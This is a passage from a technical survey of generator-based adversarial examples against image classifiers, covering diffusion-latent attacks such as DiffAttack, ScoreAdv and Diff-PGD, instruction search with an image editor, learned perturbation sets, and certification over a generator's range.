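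For example, let the latent be a single number with $z_{t-1} = 1$, $\bar\alpha_{t-1} = 0.81$ and $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$, and suppose the network predicts noise of 0.5. Inversion then gives $z_t = 0.995$. Denoising returns exactly 1 if the network predicts 0.5 again, but 0.988 if it predicts 0.55. Errors like this can add up over 20 or 50 steps, so even an unedited photo comes back slightly changed.

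The text prompt can make this worse. Most text-driven models run the network once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and combine the predictions as $w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) + (1 - w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)$. A guidance scale $w$ above 1 exaggerates the effect of the prompt. In *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) use a scale of 0 for inversion and 2.5 for denoising, so the denoising does not exactly reverse the inversion. They compensate by adjusting the numbers that represent the empty prompt until the reconstruction is close to the photo.

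### The gradient and its shortcuts

The attacker now changes the latent, denoises it, decodes the result and computes the target model's loss. Computing the gradient requires backpropagating through the target model, the decoder and every denoising step. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every run of the denoising network, so memory use grows with the number of steps. *SCA* (2024), an attack on the same kind of latent, reports that computing this gradient directly runs out of memory.

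A common shortcut, the skip gradient, omits the denoising steps from backpropagation. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the final latent, and let $J$ now be the Jacobian of the final latent with respect to the starting one. The true gradient for the starting latent is $J^\top g$, and the skip gradient replaces it with $\rho g$, where $\rho$ is a constant. A small step $\eta$ along the true gradient changes the loss by about $\eta \|J^\top g\|^2$, which is never negative. With the skip gradient, the change is about $\eta\rho\, g^\top J g$, which can be zero or negative. For example, if $J$ rotated every change by 90 degrees, the step would have no first-order effect. The shortcut is most likely to work for short denoising runs, where the final latent still resembles the starting one.

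Gradient checkpointing gives the exact gradient. It stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the others during the backward pass, which saves memory but takes more time. Jiang and colleagues found that attacks with checkpointing fooled other networks 11.9 percentage points more often than attacks with the skip gradient. However, they used 10 denoising steps with checkpointing and 50 with the skip gradient, so the difference may not come from the gradient alone. An exact gradient doesn't guarantee success. In *You Only Look One Step* (2025), full backpropagation with 30 sampling steps caused a ResNet-50 to make errors only about half the time.

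### Almost every picture is in the range

DDIM inversion accepts any picture, even one altered by a pixel attack, and denoising the resulting latent returns roughly the same picture. If the attacker can choose the latent freely, the generator's range therefore includes almost every picture. In a diffusion model that works directly on pixels, the latent has as many values as the picture. For a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, Stable Diffusion's latent has only 28 × 28 × 4 = 3,136. This limits the range to what the decoder can reproduce, but that is still nearly any picture, apart from some fine detail.

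*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) optimises the latent of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and relies on the decoder alone, without running the denoiser. It also smooths the latent periodically, presumably because the decoder by itself doesn't keep the changes smooth enough.

The denoiser adds information about which pictures are probable, since a latent drawn at random from standard normal noise usually gives a plausible one. A vector of 3,136 independent standard normal numbers nearly always has a length between 54 and 58. Jiang and colleagues let each number in the latent change by up to 0.4. If every number changed by the full amount, in a pattern unrelated to the latent, the length would rise from 56 to about 60, which practically never happens by chance. Even a modest limit on each number therefore allows latents unlike those the denoiser usually starts from. A typical length doesn't guarantee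 a plausible picture either, because the attacker picks the latent for its effect on the target model.

The number of denoising steps also affects how much the attack can change. After a full inversion, the search variable is nearly pure noise, and changing it can alter the whole layout. After a short inversion, the latent is still close to the photo, and the denoiser can mostly change details. With no steps, the attack searches the decoder's latent, or the pixels if the model has no decoder. Čermák and Adam used a similar setting to move the search between a decoder's latent code and its pixels.

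### Optimising an inverted latent

The attack of Chen and colleagues, called DiffAttack, inverts a photo for only 5 of 20 steps and then updates the latent 30 times. It is a transfer attack: the gradients come from one network, the surrogate, and the finished pictures are then tried on others. The loss has three terms besides their weights:

- The surrogate's classification loss, which the attack raises.
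- The variance of the cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each part of the picture responds to the prompt. The attack lowers this variance, so that the diffusion model no longer links the prompt to the object.
- The change in the self-attention maps, which reflect how the parts of a picture relate to each other. A penalty on this change preserves the layout.

The denoiser and the prompt, which names the photo's true class, keep the picture plausible. The starting latent, the short inversion and the self-attention penalty keep it close to the photo. None of these sets a hard limit. The cross-attention term also partly counteracts the prompt, because one way to weaken the link between the word "dog" and the dog in the picture is to make the animal look less like a dog.

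Chen and colleagues tested DiffAttack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 92.7% to 3.7%, and the average accuracy of ten other networks fell from about 89% to 39.2%. The best pixel attack lowered the other networks' average to 40.9%, but its pictures had an FID of 79.8, compared with 62.6 for DiffAttack and 57.8 for the unaltered photos. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, two pixel attacks transferred better than DiffAttack. The main experiments use FID as a proxy for what people would notice, although FID compares whole collections of pictures and doesn't measure whether an individual picture still shows its original subject.

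Shortening the inversion from 10 steps to 5 did the most to keep the pictures realistic, lowering the FID from 97.9 to 66.7 with no other safeguards. Adding the self-attention penalty and the better reconstruction together lowered it only to 62.3.

In 2023, some members of Jiang's team published Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack (ACA), which inverts the photo all the way to noise. It then optimises this noise with skip gradients and momentum, a running average of past gradients that steadies the updates. Its pictures differ more from the originals than DiffAttack's do. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) compared the two attacks with a Swin transformer as the surrogate. On a measure based on a network's features, similarity to the original photos was 0.75 for DiffAttack and 0.53 for ACA.

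### Steering each denoising step

An attacker can also let the diffusion model generate a picture and, after each denoising step, push the picture slightly towards one that the target model gets wrong. The gradient then passes only through the target model, so the attacker doesn't have to store the long chain of denoising steps. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023) proposed two such guidance techniques in *AdvDiff* and tested them on MNIST digits and ImageNet. They argue that earlier attacks often produced unrealistic pictures because they inserted the gradients of an ordinary pixel attack directly into the generation process.

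Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, first denoise the picture one step under the true class, which gives $\bar x_{t-1}$, and then compute

$$\tilde x_{t-1} = \bar x_{t-1} + \sigma_t^2 s\, \nabla_{\bar x_{t-1}} \log p_f(y' \mid \bar x_{t-1}),$$

where $y'$ is the wrong label that the attacker wants, $p_f$ is the target model's probability for it, and $s$ sets the strength. The noise variance $\sigma_t^2$ shrinks towards the end of the process, so the pushes become weaker as the picture takes shape. The denoiser keeps the picture plausible because it pulls the result back towards the true class after each push.

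Nothing in this formula ties the picture to a particular photo. Huang and Tang note that AdvDiff has no reference image, so it produces a new picture of a class and not an edit. In ScoreAdv the attacker can supply a photo $x^{\text{ref}}$. A saliency map $m$ marks the parts of the photo that matter most for the target model's prediction, and each step blends in a noisy copy of the photo:

$$x_{t-1} = \tilde x_{t-1} \odot (1 - m) + x^{\text{ref}}_{t-1} \odot m.$$

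At the last step the copy contains no noise, so wherever $m = 1$ the final picture has exactly the photo's pixels. If the map covers the main object, the attack can change little except the surroundings. This constrains the picture more strongly than any of DiffAttack's penalties, and it probably preserves the label too.

Huang and Tang tested their attack, ScoreAdv, with an OpenAI diffusion model that works on pixels and one photo from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. ScoreAdv fooled ResNet-50 in 97.6% of cases, and the same pictures fooled nine other networks in 51.2% of cases on average. The corresponding rates were 92.1% and 49.7% for AdvDiff, and 87.0% and 45.6% for DiffAttack. ScoreAdv's pictures had an FID of 44.9 and an LPIPS of 0.124, against 48.6 and 0.169 for DiffAttack. The evidence for image quality was these automated measures and example pictures. The FID values aren't comparable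 with those of Chen and colleagues, who reported an FID above 60 for DiffAttack.

The method needs little memory but a lot of computation, since it runs 1,000 denoising steps in each of three rounds and adjusts the starting noise between rounds. It also computes the classification gradient on a picture that is still noisy, although the target model was trained on clean ones. Jiang and colleagues, who add similar adjustments to their own attack, reduce this problem by giving the classifier the diffusion model's current estimate of the clean picture, mixed with the original photo.

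*NatADiff* (2025) also steers the denoising. The paper describes guiding it toward the region where the true and wrong classes overlap, so that the errors transfer better to other networks. This makes the label harder to judge, because a picture in the overlap may contain features of both classes.

### A pixel step followed by noising and denoising

Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, keep the ordinary pixel attack and its $\ell_\infty$ ball. Before the target model sees a candidate, they add noise to it for $K$ steps and remove the noise again. Writing $D_K$ for this operation, each round of their attack, Diff-PGD, computes

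$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\Big(x^t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x^t} L\big(f(D_K(x^t)), y\big)\Big).$$

The added noise hides faint pixel patterns, and the denoiser replaces them with details that are common in photographs. If $\bar\alpha_K = 0.96$, for example, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 26 levels out of 255. That is more than the 16 levels by which the attack may change a pixel. A larger $K$ lets the denoiser change more of the photo.

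The operation $D_K$ is only loosely a projection onto plausible pictures. It involves random noise, it doesn't look for the nearest plausible picture, and applying it a second time changes the picture again. The only metric projection in the formula is the clipping to the pixel ball. The denoised picture never replaces $x^t$. Strictly speaking, Diff-PGD is composition, with the pixels as the search variable and the denoiser as the generator.

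Xue and colleagues also offer a faster version that treats the Jacobian of $D_K$ as a constant. It computes the gradient at the denoised image and applies it directly to $x^t$, which halves the running time and cuts graphics memory use by three quarters. This shortcut brings the method closer to a true projection method. In lazy projection, a known variant of projected gradient descent, the steps accumulate in an unprojected point, and each gradient is computed at the projection of that point. The faster version does the same, with $D_K$ in place of the projection.

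The attack returns two pictures. The final $x^n$ stays within 16 levels of the photo but hasn't been through the denoiser, while $D_K(x^n)$ looks more natural but can exceed that limit. For printed patches that an attacker sticks on real objects, Xue and colleagues remove this limit, so only the denoiser constrains the patch. They printed such patches, photographed them on a computer mouse and a backpack, and showed that the patches could fool the classifier.

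In the main digital test, on 250 ImageNet photos with ResNet-50 as the target model, Xue and colleagues set $K$ to 3 out of 50 steps and report a high success rate after more than five rounds. Jiang and colleagues report that a version with momentum fooled ResNet-50 in 96.8% of cases and nine other networks in 57.5%, with an LPIPS of 0.29. Xue and colleagues use example pictures and enlarged maps of the changes to support the claim that people would notice the changes less. Jiang and colleagues compared examples of their own and found the momentum version's changes noticeable.

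### Preference alignment for conflicting goals

An attacker wants the edited picture to look like the photo and to fool as many networks as possible. If one loss function combines both goals, the optimiser can improve the attack by making the picture look less like the photo. Jiang and colleagues call this reward hacking, a term from reinforcement learning for exploiting a flawed objective. When they gave resemblance more weight in a combined loss, the pictures stayed closer to the photos but fooled fewer networks.

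They therefore split the work into two stages and present it as preference alignment, which normally means adapting a model to what people like. The first stage aims only for resemblance to the single photo under attack. It trains LoRA parameters, a small set of extra weights inside the diffusion model, to predict the noise in noisy copies of that photo. Afterwards, even a disturbed latent decodes to something close to the photo. The second stage keeps these weights fixed and changes each number in the latent by at most 0.4 to fool the surrogate.

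This drops the assumption that the generator is fixed. Each photo now gets its own slightly retrained generator, whose pictures near the inverted latent presumably vary less than they did before the retraining. One could also say that the first stage shapes the allowed set before the second stage searches it.

The table shows their results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. SSIM, the structural similarity index, is 1 for identical pictures.

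| Attack | ResNet-50 fooled | Nine other networks fooled | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photos | 7.0% | 6.8% | 0 | 1 |
| Diff-PGD with momentum | 96.8% | 57.5% | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| ACA | 88.3% | 59.5% | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Two stages, skip gradient | 99.6% | 75.3% | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Two stages, checkpointing | 99.7% | 88.0% | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Two stages, changing the prompt | 99.5% | 62.1% | 0.09 | 0.82 |

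The two-stage attacks fool more networks than ACA and stay closer to the photos. The first stage seems to provide the resemblance, but the transfer to other networks seems to come from two additions rather than from the split into stages. The full method also pushes the picture at individual denoising steps, and it averages gradients over half-finished pictures with random changes in size and brightness. Without these additions, the skip-gradient version fooled the other networks in only 48.3% of cases, fewer than ACA.

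In the last row, changing the prompt's embedding, the numbers that encode its text, preserved the photos best by a wide margin. This is surprising because *SCA* advises against such changes, on the grounds that the embedding carries much of the picture's meaning. The retrained weights may explain the result, since they hold the picture close to the photo whatever the prompt. Chen and colleagues had rejected changes to the prompt because the resulting errors rarely transferred, and in this test too those errors transferred less than the ones from changing the latent.

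The team scored the pictures automatically and also inspected them, finding that most changes were subtle and in the background. One score, an estimate of aesthetic quality, was 5.39 for the checkpointing attack and 4.99 for the untouched photos. A picture can evidently score higher by looking more like the polished output of a diffusion model, so this score is poor evidence that an edit is faithful.

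### Searching over instructions to an image editor

Recent image editors accept a photo and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "make it a foggy morning". These editors again have the form $G(x, a)$, except that the control value $a$ is now a sentence. The attacker doesn't need to invert the photo or send a gradient through the denoiser. Song and colleagues use the editor FLUX.2 this way in their Adversarial Scenario Attack.

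They allow three kinds of edit, which change the background, the weather and atmosphere, or the material and colour of surfaces. The attacker sees only the target model's confidence scores and may query it at most 100 times per photo. Each instruction $a$ gets the score

$$\max_{c \neq y} f_c(G(x, a)) - f_y(G(x, a)),$$

which is positive when the target model prefers a wrong class. In each round, a multimodal language model, Gemma 4 E4B, looks at the photo and the earlier results and proposes one instruction of each kind. In the next round it refines the best one and avoids what the others had in common.

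The search also combines instructions. Suppose fog scores −0.1, dark green paint −0.3 and a gravel beach −0.4. The search starts with fog and adds the paint. If the combination scores −0.05, it keeps both and tries adding the beach. If all three together score 0.02, the target model has made an error. The search drops any addition that doesn't raise the score.

The editor's training keeps the pictures plausible, and starting from the photo ties the result to the input, but an instruction can still replace the object. Gemma is therefore instructed not to name another class, swap the object or ask for unnatural damage. When the target model makes an error, Gemma also compares the edited picture with the original and rejects the edit if the main object has changed or the result looks implausible.

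Song and colleagues tested the search on 1,000 ImageNet photos. The table compares it with MCGAttack, an earlier attack that first trains on other networks. The query counts cover only successful attacks.

| Target model | Instruction search | Queries | MCGAttack | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.1% | 9.1 | 82.6% | 4.2 |
| ConvNeXt | 87.2% | 13.8 | 49.4% | 30.0 |
| Swin | 89.3% | 12.8 | 23.8% | 30.8 |
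| MambaVision | 77.9% | 14.5 | 20.9% | 34.7 |

These are high success rates for so few queries, and each picture took only 26 seconds on average. The comparison is uneven, though, because most earlier query-based attacks can make only small pixel changes, whereas an instruction can replace the entire background. Against the Swin transformer, the edited pictures had an FID of 60.6 and a similarity of 0.78 to the originals, compared with 66.2 and 0.53 for ACA.

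If an instruction mentioned an ImageNet class, the team didn't count a prediction of that class as a success. For example, if the instruction asks for a dog in front of a church, "church" is a reasonable answer. Between 0.9% and 6.5% of the instructions mentioned a class.

The check on validity is weaker, because the model that proposes the edits also approves them, and the search continues after each rejection. If Gemma wrongly accepts 5% of invalid edits, its mistakes are independent, and the search produces ten invalid edits that fool the target model, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The success rates therefore depend on how reliably a fairly small language model judges validity.

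Song and colleagues also reused the successful instructions on 50 other photos of each class, 21,500 in all. Averaged over 11 networks, instructions found with the Swin transformer led to errors on 43.4% of these photos, compared with 31.1% for instructions from a version without the guided search. They conclude that whole classes share weaknesses to certain natural changes.

That may be true, but the percentages overstate it. They appear to count every photo that a network misclassifies after the edit, including those it would have got wrong anyway. Classes without a successful instruction count as zero, so the full search also scores higher simply by succeeding on more classes. The instructions found with Swin caused errors on 36.7% of photos for Swin but 49.5% for ResNet-50, which suggests they mostly make photos harder for any network. Running the same photos through the editor with a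 neutral instruction would show how many of the errors come from the chosen scenario.

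## Plausible edits that the generator cannot produce

A search through a generator can only find errors on images the generator can produce. If the target model mislabels a fog edit, that error is still valid even though the generator can't produce other kinds of fog. But a model that labels a thousand foggy edits correctly may still fail on a real foggy photo unlike any of them. Missing edits therefore matter most when a search finds no errors, or when someone uses the set of images a generator can produce to train or certify a classifier.

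### How real variation goes missing

Reconstruction error removes some detail from every output, so no slider setting of a Fader Network returns the pores and stray hairs of the original photo. Khine and colleagues restore this detail by adding only the generated difference to the photo, but that doesn't help with new detail, such as the weave of a scarf, which the decoder can only draw as a blur.

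Other pictures are missing because the generator has no control that produces them. None of the AttGAN sliders that Joshi and colleagues searched turns the head, so a gender classifier could fail on every face in profile without their search revealing it.

The generator may also never learn to produce a condition that appears in only a few training photos, or may produce it only for unusual control values. In the second case, a search can still find the condition, although random sampling will mostly miss it.

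Entangled attributes exclude some combinations. Suppose one unit of a glasses slider also makes the face look five years older. The search can undo the ageing if there is a separate age slider to move back, but otherwise it cannot test the same person at the same age with glasses.

Attacks on diffusion latents are a special case, because a diffusion model can generate almost any picture if its latent can take any value. The edits these attacks exclude therefore depend mainly on how the attacker limits the latent.

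### Two requirements for a learned set

Wong and Kolter give a way to measure omissions. They train a generator on pairs of pictures, where $\tilde x$ is a changed version of $x$, and define the allowed set as

$$S(x) = \{g(z, x) : \|z\| \le \epsilon\}.$$

The latent code $z$ says which change to make, and the radius $\epsilon$ limits how unusual the change can be.

The first requirement is the necessary subset property. For a pair $(x, \tilde x)$ it holds with approximation error at most $\delta$ if

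$$\text{there is an } x' \in S(x) \text{ with } d(x', \tilde x) < \delta,$$

where $d$ is a distance such as mean squared error. In other words, the set contains a close copy of the change that really happened. Checking this means inverting the generator for $\tilde x$.

The second requirement, sufficient likelihood, applies when the codes are random. Each code then defines a probability distribution over pictures centred on $g(z, x)$, and the average density they assign to $\tilde x$ must be at least some threshold. A snow generator that draws a blizzard once in a million samples could meet the first requirement for blizzards but do badly on the second. An adversarial search mainly needs the first because it can search for codes that produce blizzards, whereas someone who adds random samples to a training set needs the second.

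A set can satisfy the necessary subset property and still contain implausible images, because the property only limits what the set leaves out. The set of all possible images, for example, satisfies it with zero error for every pair. Showing that $S(x)$ is a good set therefore requires both a low approximation error and a separate test for implausible outputs.

### What the theorem guarantees

Wong and Kolter use a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, its encoder takes both pictures of a pair and outputs a normal distribution over codes. A second network, the prior, takes only $x$ and outputs another normal distribution, with mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. The decoder $g$ is trained to reproduce $\tilde x$ from a code and $x$. The training loss has the usual two parts, but the second now penalizes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the encoder's distribution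 from the prior's.

Theorem 1 connects this loss to the necessary subset property. Let $R$ be a lower bound on the average log-likelihood of $\tilde x$ under the encoder's codes, and let $\tfrac12 \sum_i K_i$ be an upper bound on the KL divergence, with one $K_i$ for each latent dimension. Let $m$ be the number of pixel values and $r$ the radius that contains a share $1 - \alpha$ of a standard normal distribution over codes. Then some code $z$ satisfies

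$$\left\|\frac{z - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right\|_2 \le Br + \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i K_i}, \qquad \|g(z, x) - \tilde x\|_2^2 \le -\frac{2R + m\log(2\pi)}{1 - \alpha}.$$

$B$ is a constant that depends on the $K_i$ and approaches 1 as they approach zero. In words, if the autoencoder reconstructs the changed pictures well and the prior roughly agrees with the encoder, a good match for $\tilde x$ exists not too far from the centre of the prior.

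The proof uses an averaging argument. Suppose that codes drawn from the encoder have an average squared error of 10, and that half of them lie within the radius $r$ of the encoder's centre. If every code in that half had an error above 20, the overall average would exceed 10, so at least one has an error of 20 or less. The proof then converts this code's distance from the encoder's centre into a distance from the prior's centre, using the facts that the two centres are at most $\sqrt{\sum_i K_i}$ apart and that the encoder's distribution is at most $B$ times as wide as the prior in any direction.

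The guarantee is weak for the sets the paper uses. The CIFAR-10 model has about 500 latent dimensions, so half of the codes lie within a radius of about 22. Its average KL divergence is 69.3, which makes $\sqrt{\sum_i K_i}$ at least 11.8. The theorem therefore guarantees a good match only within a radius of at least 34, while the set has a radius of 28. Shrinking $r$ to about 16 would reduce the total to 28, but practically none of the codes lie that close to the centre, so the error bound would be useless. The theorem is a good reason to train this kind of model, but measurements are needed to show that the resulting set covers real changes.

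### The measured omissions

Wong and Kolter measured the approximation error on test pictures for three kinds of change:

- Rotating, resizing and moving handwritten digits gave an error of 0.11.
- Twelve common corruptions of CIFAR-10 pictures, including blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, gave 0.005.
- Real changes of lighting, from a dataset with a thousand scenes under 25 lighting conditions each, gave 0.006.

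These are mean squared errors, so an error of 0.005 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.07 per pixel value. That is 18 levels out of 255 if the values run from 0 to 1, or 4 to 5 levels if the team first divided them by the dataset's standard deviation, as is common. Either way, the gap between a real corrupted picture and its closest copy in the set isn't negligible compared with the 8 levels that a typical pixel attack may use. The errors are also averages, so they can be low even if the set misses some pairs badly.

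The true omissions may be smaller than the measured ones, because any code that the search finds gives only an upper limit on the distance to the generator's nearest output. A better search can lower that limit. For the digits, the encoder's guess gave an error of 0.29, and 50 steps of gradient descent reduced it to 0.11.

Coverage also depends on the radius. Half of the CIFAR-10 corruptions have codes within 3.9 of the centre, and three quarters within 10.2. At a radius of 5, the set excludes almost all snow, frost, fog, elastic distortion and glass blur, but still contains defocus blur and JPEG compression.

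All of this relies on paired data. Pairs are easy to produce for corruptions that a program can apply, and one changed version of each digit was enough to match the error from unlimited versions. Real lighting required photographing every scene 25 times. It is hard to see how to collect pairs for age or nose shape.

The same measurement would be informative for a current instruction-based editor such as FLUX.2. One could photograph a scene in clear weather and in fog, then search for the instruction whose edit of the clear photo comes closest to the foggy one. Song and colleagues' success rates measure how often edits fool a classifier, not how many real scenes the editor can reproduce. Pixel distance would be a poor score because no instruction can specify exactly where all the fog is.

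### Training on the learned set

Wong and Kolter then trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on their learned corruptions. The table gives accuracy in percent. The three new corruptions are Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation, none of which was in the training data for the generator or the classifiers. The last two columns give accuracy after an adversarial search within the learned set.

| Training pictures | Unaltered | Known corruptions | New corruptions | Search, radius 3.9 | Search, radius 10.2 |
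|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered only | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| The corrupted pictures themselves | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random samples from the learned set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Worst cases from the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

(The paper's text gives 17.8% for the second row at radius 3.9, but in its own table that is the figure for 10.2.)

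The last two columns favour the classifiers that trained on the same set, so the new corruptions are the more interesting test. On these, training on the learned set beat training on the corrupted pictures by almost 5 points. This is decent evidence that robustness can extend a little beyond what the generator learned, though Gaussian blur closely resembles the defocus blur in the training data. The adversarial search added only 0.3 points over random samples, so most of the benefit came from the set's variety.

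Lighting gave a different result in a task that involved labelling the material at every pixel, such as fabric or plastic. Under ordinary changes of light, networks trained on the real lighting variations labelled 45.2% of pixels correctly, against 41.7% for adversarial training on the learned set. Under the worst lighting that a search of the full set could find, adversarial training did better, with 35.4% against 27.1%. When the generator only approximates real lighting, robustness to the generator's lighting can apparently reduce accuracy somewhat under real light.

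### Sets learned without pairs

In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) prove that a classifier can in some cases learn to be robust without any description of the allowed set. The learner must be able to consult a perfect attack that either returns an error or confirms that there is none. But as they point out, somebody still has to build the set into that attack.

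Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, learn the set of plausible edits from two unmatched collections, such as street signs in clear weather and other street signs in snow. An image-to-image network, MUNIT, separates what a picture shows from the conditions it was taken in, and learns to turn pictures from the first collection into plausible members of the second. Two numbers for small pictures, or eight for larger ones, control the result, such as whether the snow is a dusting or a blizzard.

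Robey and colleagues train classifiers on the generated pictures in three ways. One adds random samples, another draws several samples and keeps those with the highest loss, and the third follows the gradient to a high loss. On most tasks, the two sampling methods did at least as well as the gradient method. On house numbers brighter than those in the training set, taking 50 gradient steps instead of one lowered accuracy from 81.9% to 76.3%. Robey and colleagues suggest that more steps find more challenging variation. The extra steps may also find more implausible pictures, and training on those would do little to improve accuracy on real ones.

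Their most direct test of shifts outside the set uses pictures of street signs, graded by the severity of the shift. The generator learned from levels 0 and 2, and the test pictures came from levels 3 to 5. The comparison classifier trained on labelled pictures from levels 0 and 2, while the model-based classifier had labels only for level 0.

| Condition | Comparison, level 3 | Model-based, level 3 | Comparison, level 5 | Model-based, level 5 |
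|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 86.5% | 88.0% | 60.9% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 55.2% | 83.9% | 47.5% | 70.1% |
| Loss of colour | 87.9% | 90.5% | 78.8% | 89.4% |
| Rain | 72.7% | 80.7% | 66.9% | 74.8% |

The benefit extended to more severe versions of the same condition, though not completely. The model-based classifier still scored 17 points lower on snow at level 5 than at level 3.

In another comparison, a mismatched generator improved accuracy less than a matched one. For street signs in snow, ordinary training reached 52.0% accuracy. Training with random samples from a generator that had learned snow from the same street-sign dataset raised this to 74.5%, while using a generator that had learned snow from ImageNet pictures with artificial snow raised it only to 62.2%. The second gain is a bit less than half the first, presumably because the ImageNet generator's snow looks different.

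Robey and colleagues also chain two generators to cover conditions that occur together, which raised accuracy on pictures with both low contrast and fog from 8.4% to 23.2%. Their formula, $G_1(G_2(x, \delta), \delta)$, uses the same control values $\delta$ for both generators. If the code follows the formula, the two conditions can't vary independently, so the combined set leaves out most of the combinations of contrast and fog that separate control values would allow.

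In all of these tests, the generator had learned the kind of change in the test pictures. The tests therefore show that training helps with stronger, combined or differently drawn versions of a known change, but not that training on snow helps with graffiti, for example. The paper acknowledges that nothing guarantees a learned generator reflects natural conditions.

### Rare variation and adversarial mixing

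Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, generate changed pictures with StyleGAN instead of collecting them. StyleGAN is a face generator whose latent code has separate parts for coarse features, such as pose, and fine ones, such as the colour scheme. They invert a training photo to find its code, keep the coarse part, and replace the fine part with one that raises the classifier's loss. They search for this replacement by trying several random fine codes and improving each with small gradient steps.

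This assumes that the fine part never affects the correct label, which is reasonable when labelling smiles but would be wrong when labelling hair colour. It also keeps the coarse part fixed, so the set contains no changes of pose.

Their experiment with coloured digits tests what happens when a variation is rare in a generator's training data. The test digits were red, green or blue, and the team made red increasingly dominant in StyleGAN's training data. The table gives the accuracy of a simple linear classifier.

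| Generator's training data | Random fine codes | Adversarial fine codes |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced colours | 88.55% | 85.07% |
| 99% red | 83.18% | 85.02% |
| 99.9% red | 53.56% | 85.00% |

With 99.9% red digits, random sampling hardly ever produced green or blue ones, and the classifier failed on them, but adversarial search kept finding them. The rare colours were still in the generator's range but had a low likelihood, which illustrates the difference between Wong and Kolter's two requirements. If the generator had been unable to produce blue digits, no search could have helped. With balanced data, random sampling did better than adversarial search, which Gowal and colleagues attribute to the instability of adversarial training.

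On unaltered celebrity photos, adversarial mixing raised a smile classifier's accuracy from 90.22% to 92.29%, while random mixing raised it to 90.36%. Adversarial mixing also raised accuracy on three other attributes by 1 to 2 points. These gains are modest, but the test photos were real, not generated by StyleGAN, so some of the robustness carried over to real images.

### What a certificate over the range proves

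A certificate rules out the errors that a failed search may have missed, but only within the range. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) states the property to prove as

$$x \in S(\bar x) \implies C_f(x) = \bar y,$$

where $\bar x$ is a particular picture with label $\bar y$, $S(\bar x)$ is a set defined by a generator, and $C_f$ is the classifier's prediction. One can treat the generator and the classifier as a single network whose input is the latent code. A verifier then computes bounds on the outputs for a whole region of codes at once, replacing curved functions such as the sigmoid with simpler shapes that enclose them. If the correct label wins everywhere within the bounds, no code in the region can cause an error. If it doesn't, the bounds may just be too loose.

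A benchmark in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) poses this problem for handwritten digits. The generator slants a digit, and the task is to prove that a classifier is right for every code in a ball around the average slant. A proof covers infinitely many pictures, which testing cannot do. But it holds for only one original digit at a time, and it doesn't cover codes outside the ball or changes other than slant. It also doesn't cover the slanted digits people actually write, because the generator fails to reproduce them exactly.

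The proof would extend to real slanted versions of the digit if the classifier also kept its label whenever a picture in $S(\bar x)$ moved by a pixel distance of up to 2, and if every real version lay within 2 of some picture in the set. A verifier could try to prove the first condition. The second is the necessary subset property, which measurements on test pairs can support but can't prove for every digit that somebody might write.

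Wong and Kolter certify their classifiers with randomized smoothing instead. The classifier labels many versions of a picture, each made with a different random code, and the most common label becomes the result. If a share $p$ of the versions receive that label, the result can't change when the centre of the random codes moves by less than $s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $s$ is the size of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This bound, the certified radius, is 4.1 when $s = 3.19$ and $p = 0.9$. Because $p$ is estimated from 10,000 samples, each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

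With this amount of noise, they certified 39.4% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures at radius 3.9 and none at 10.2. The same classifier was right on 65.0% of pictures with the three new corruptions, slightly below the 68.1% for a classifier trained only on unaltered pictures. With noise of size 0.84 or 1.22, accuracy on the new corruptions was about 84%, but the certificates at radius 3.9 covered 0% and 15.3% of the test pictures, respectively. The classifier with the strongest certificates over the learned set was therefore the least accurate on corruptions outside it. For lighting, the certificate covered 12.4% of pixels at a radius that contains half of the lighting changes.

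When smoothing over a generator, the certificate covers versions $g(z + \text{noise}, x)$, all made from the original picture $x$. But a deployed classifier receives only the changed picture $\tilde x = g(z, x)$, so the versions it can make are $g(\text{noise}, \tilde x)$. With pixel noise the two are the same, because adding a change and then adding noise is the same as adding their sum. With a generator, adding fog to a picture that is already foggy can give something quite different from one thicker layer of fog. So the guarantee applies to the deployed classifier only if the generator's changes combine in the same way as their codes, and nothing in the training enforces that.

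## Images in the generator's range that are not valid edits

Edits missing from a generator's range can hide a classifier's errors, while invalid images inside the range can cause a search to report errors that the classifier never made.

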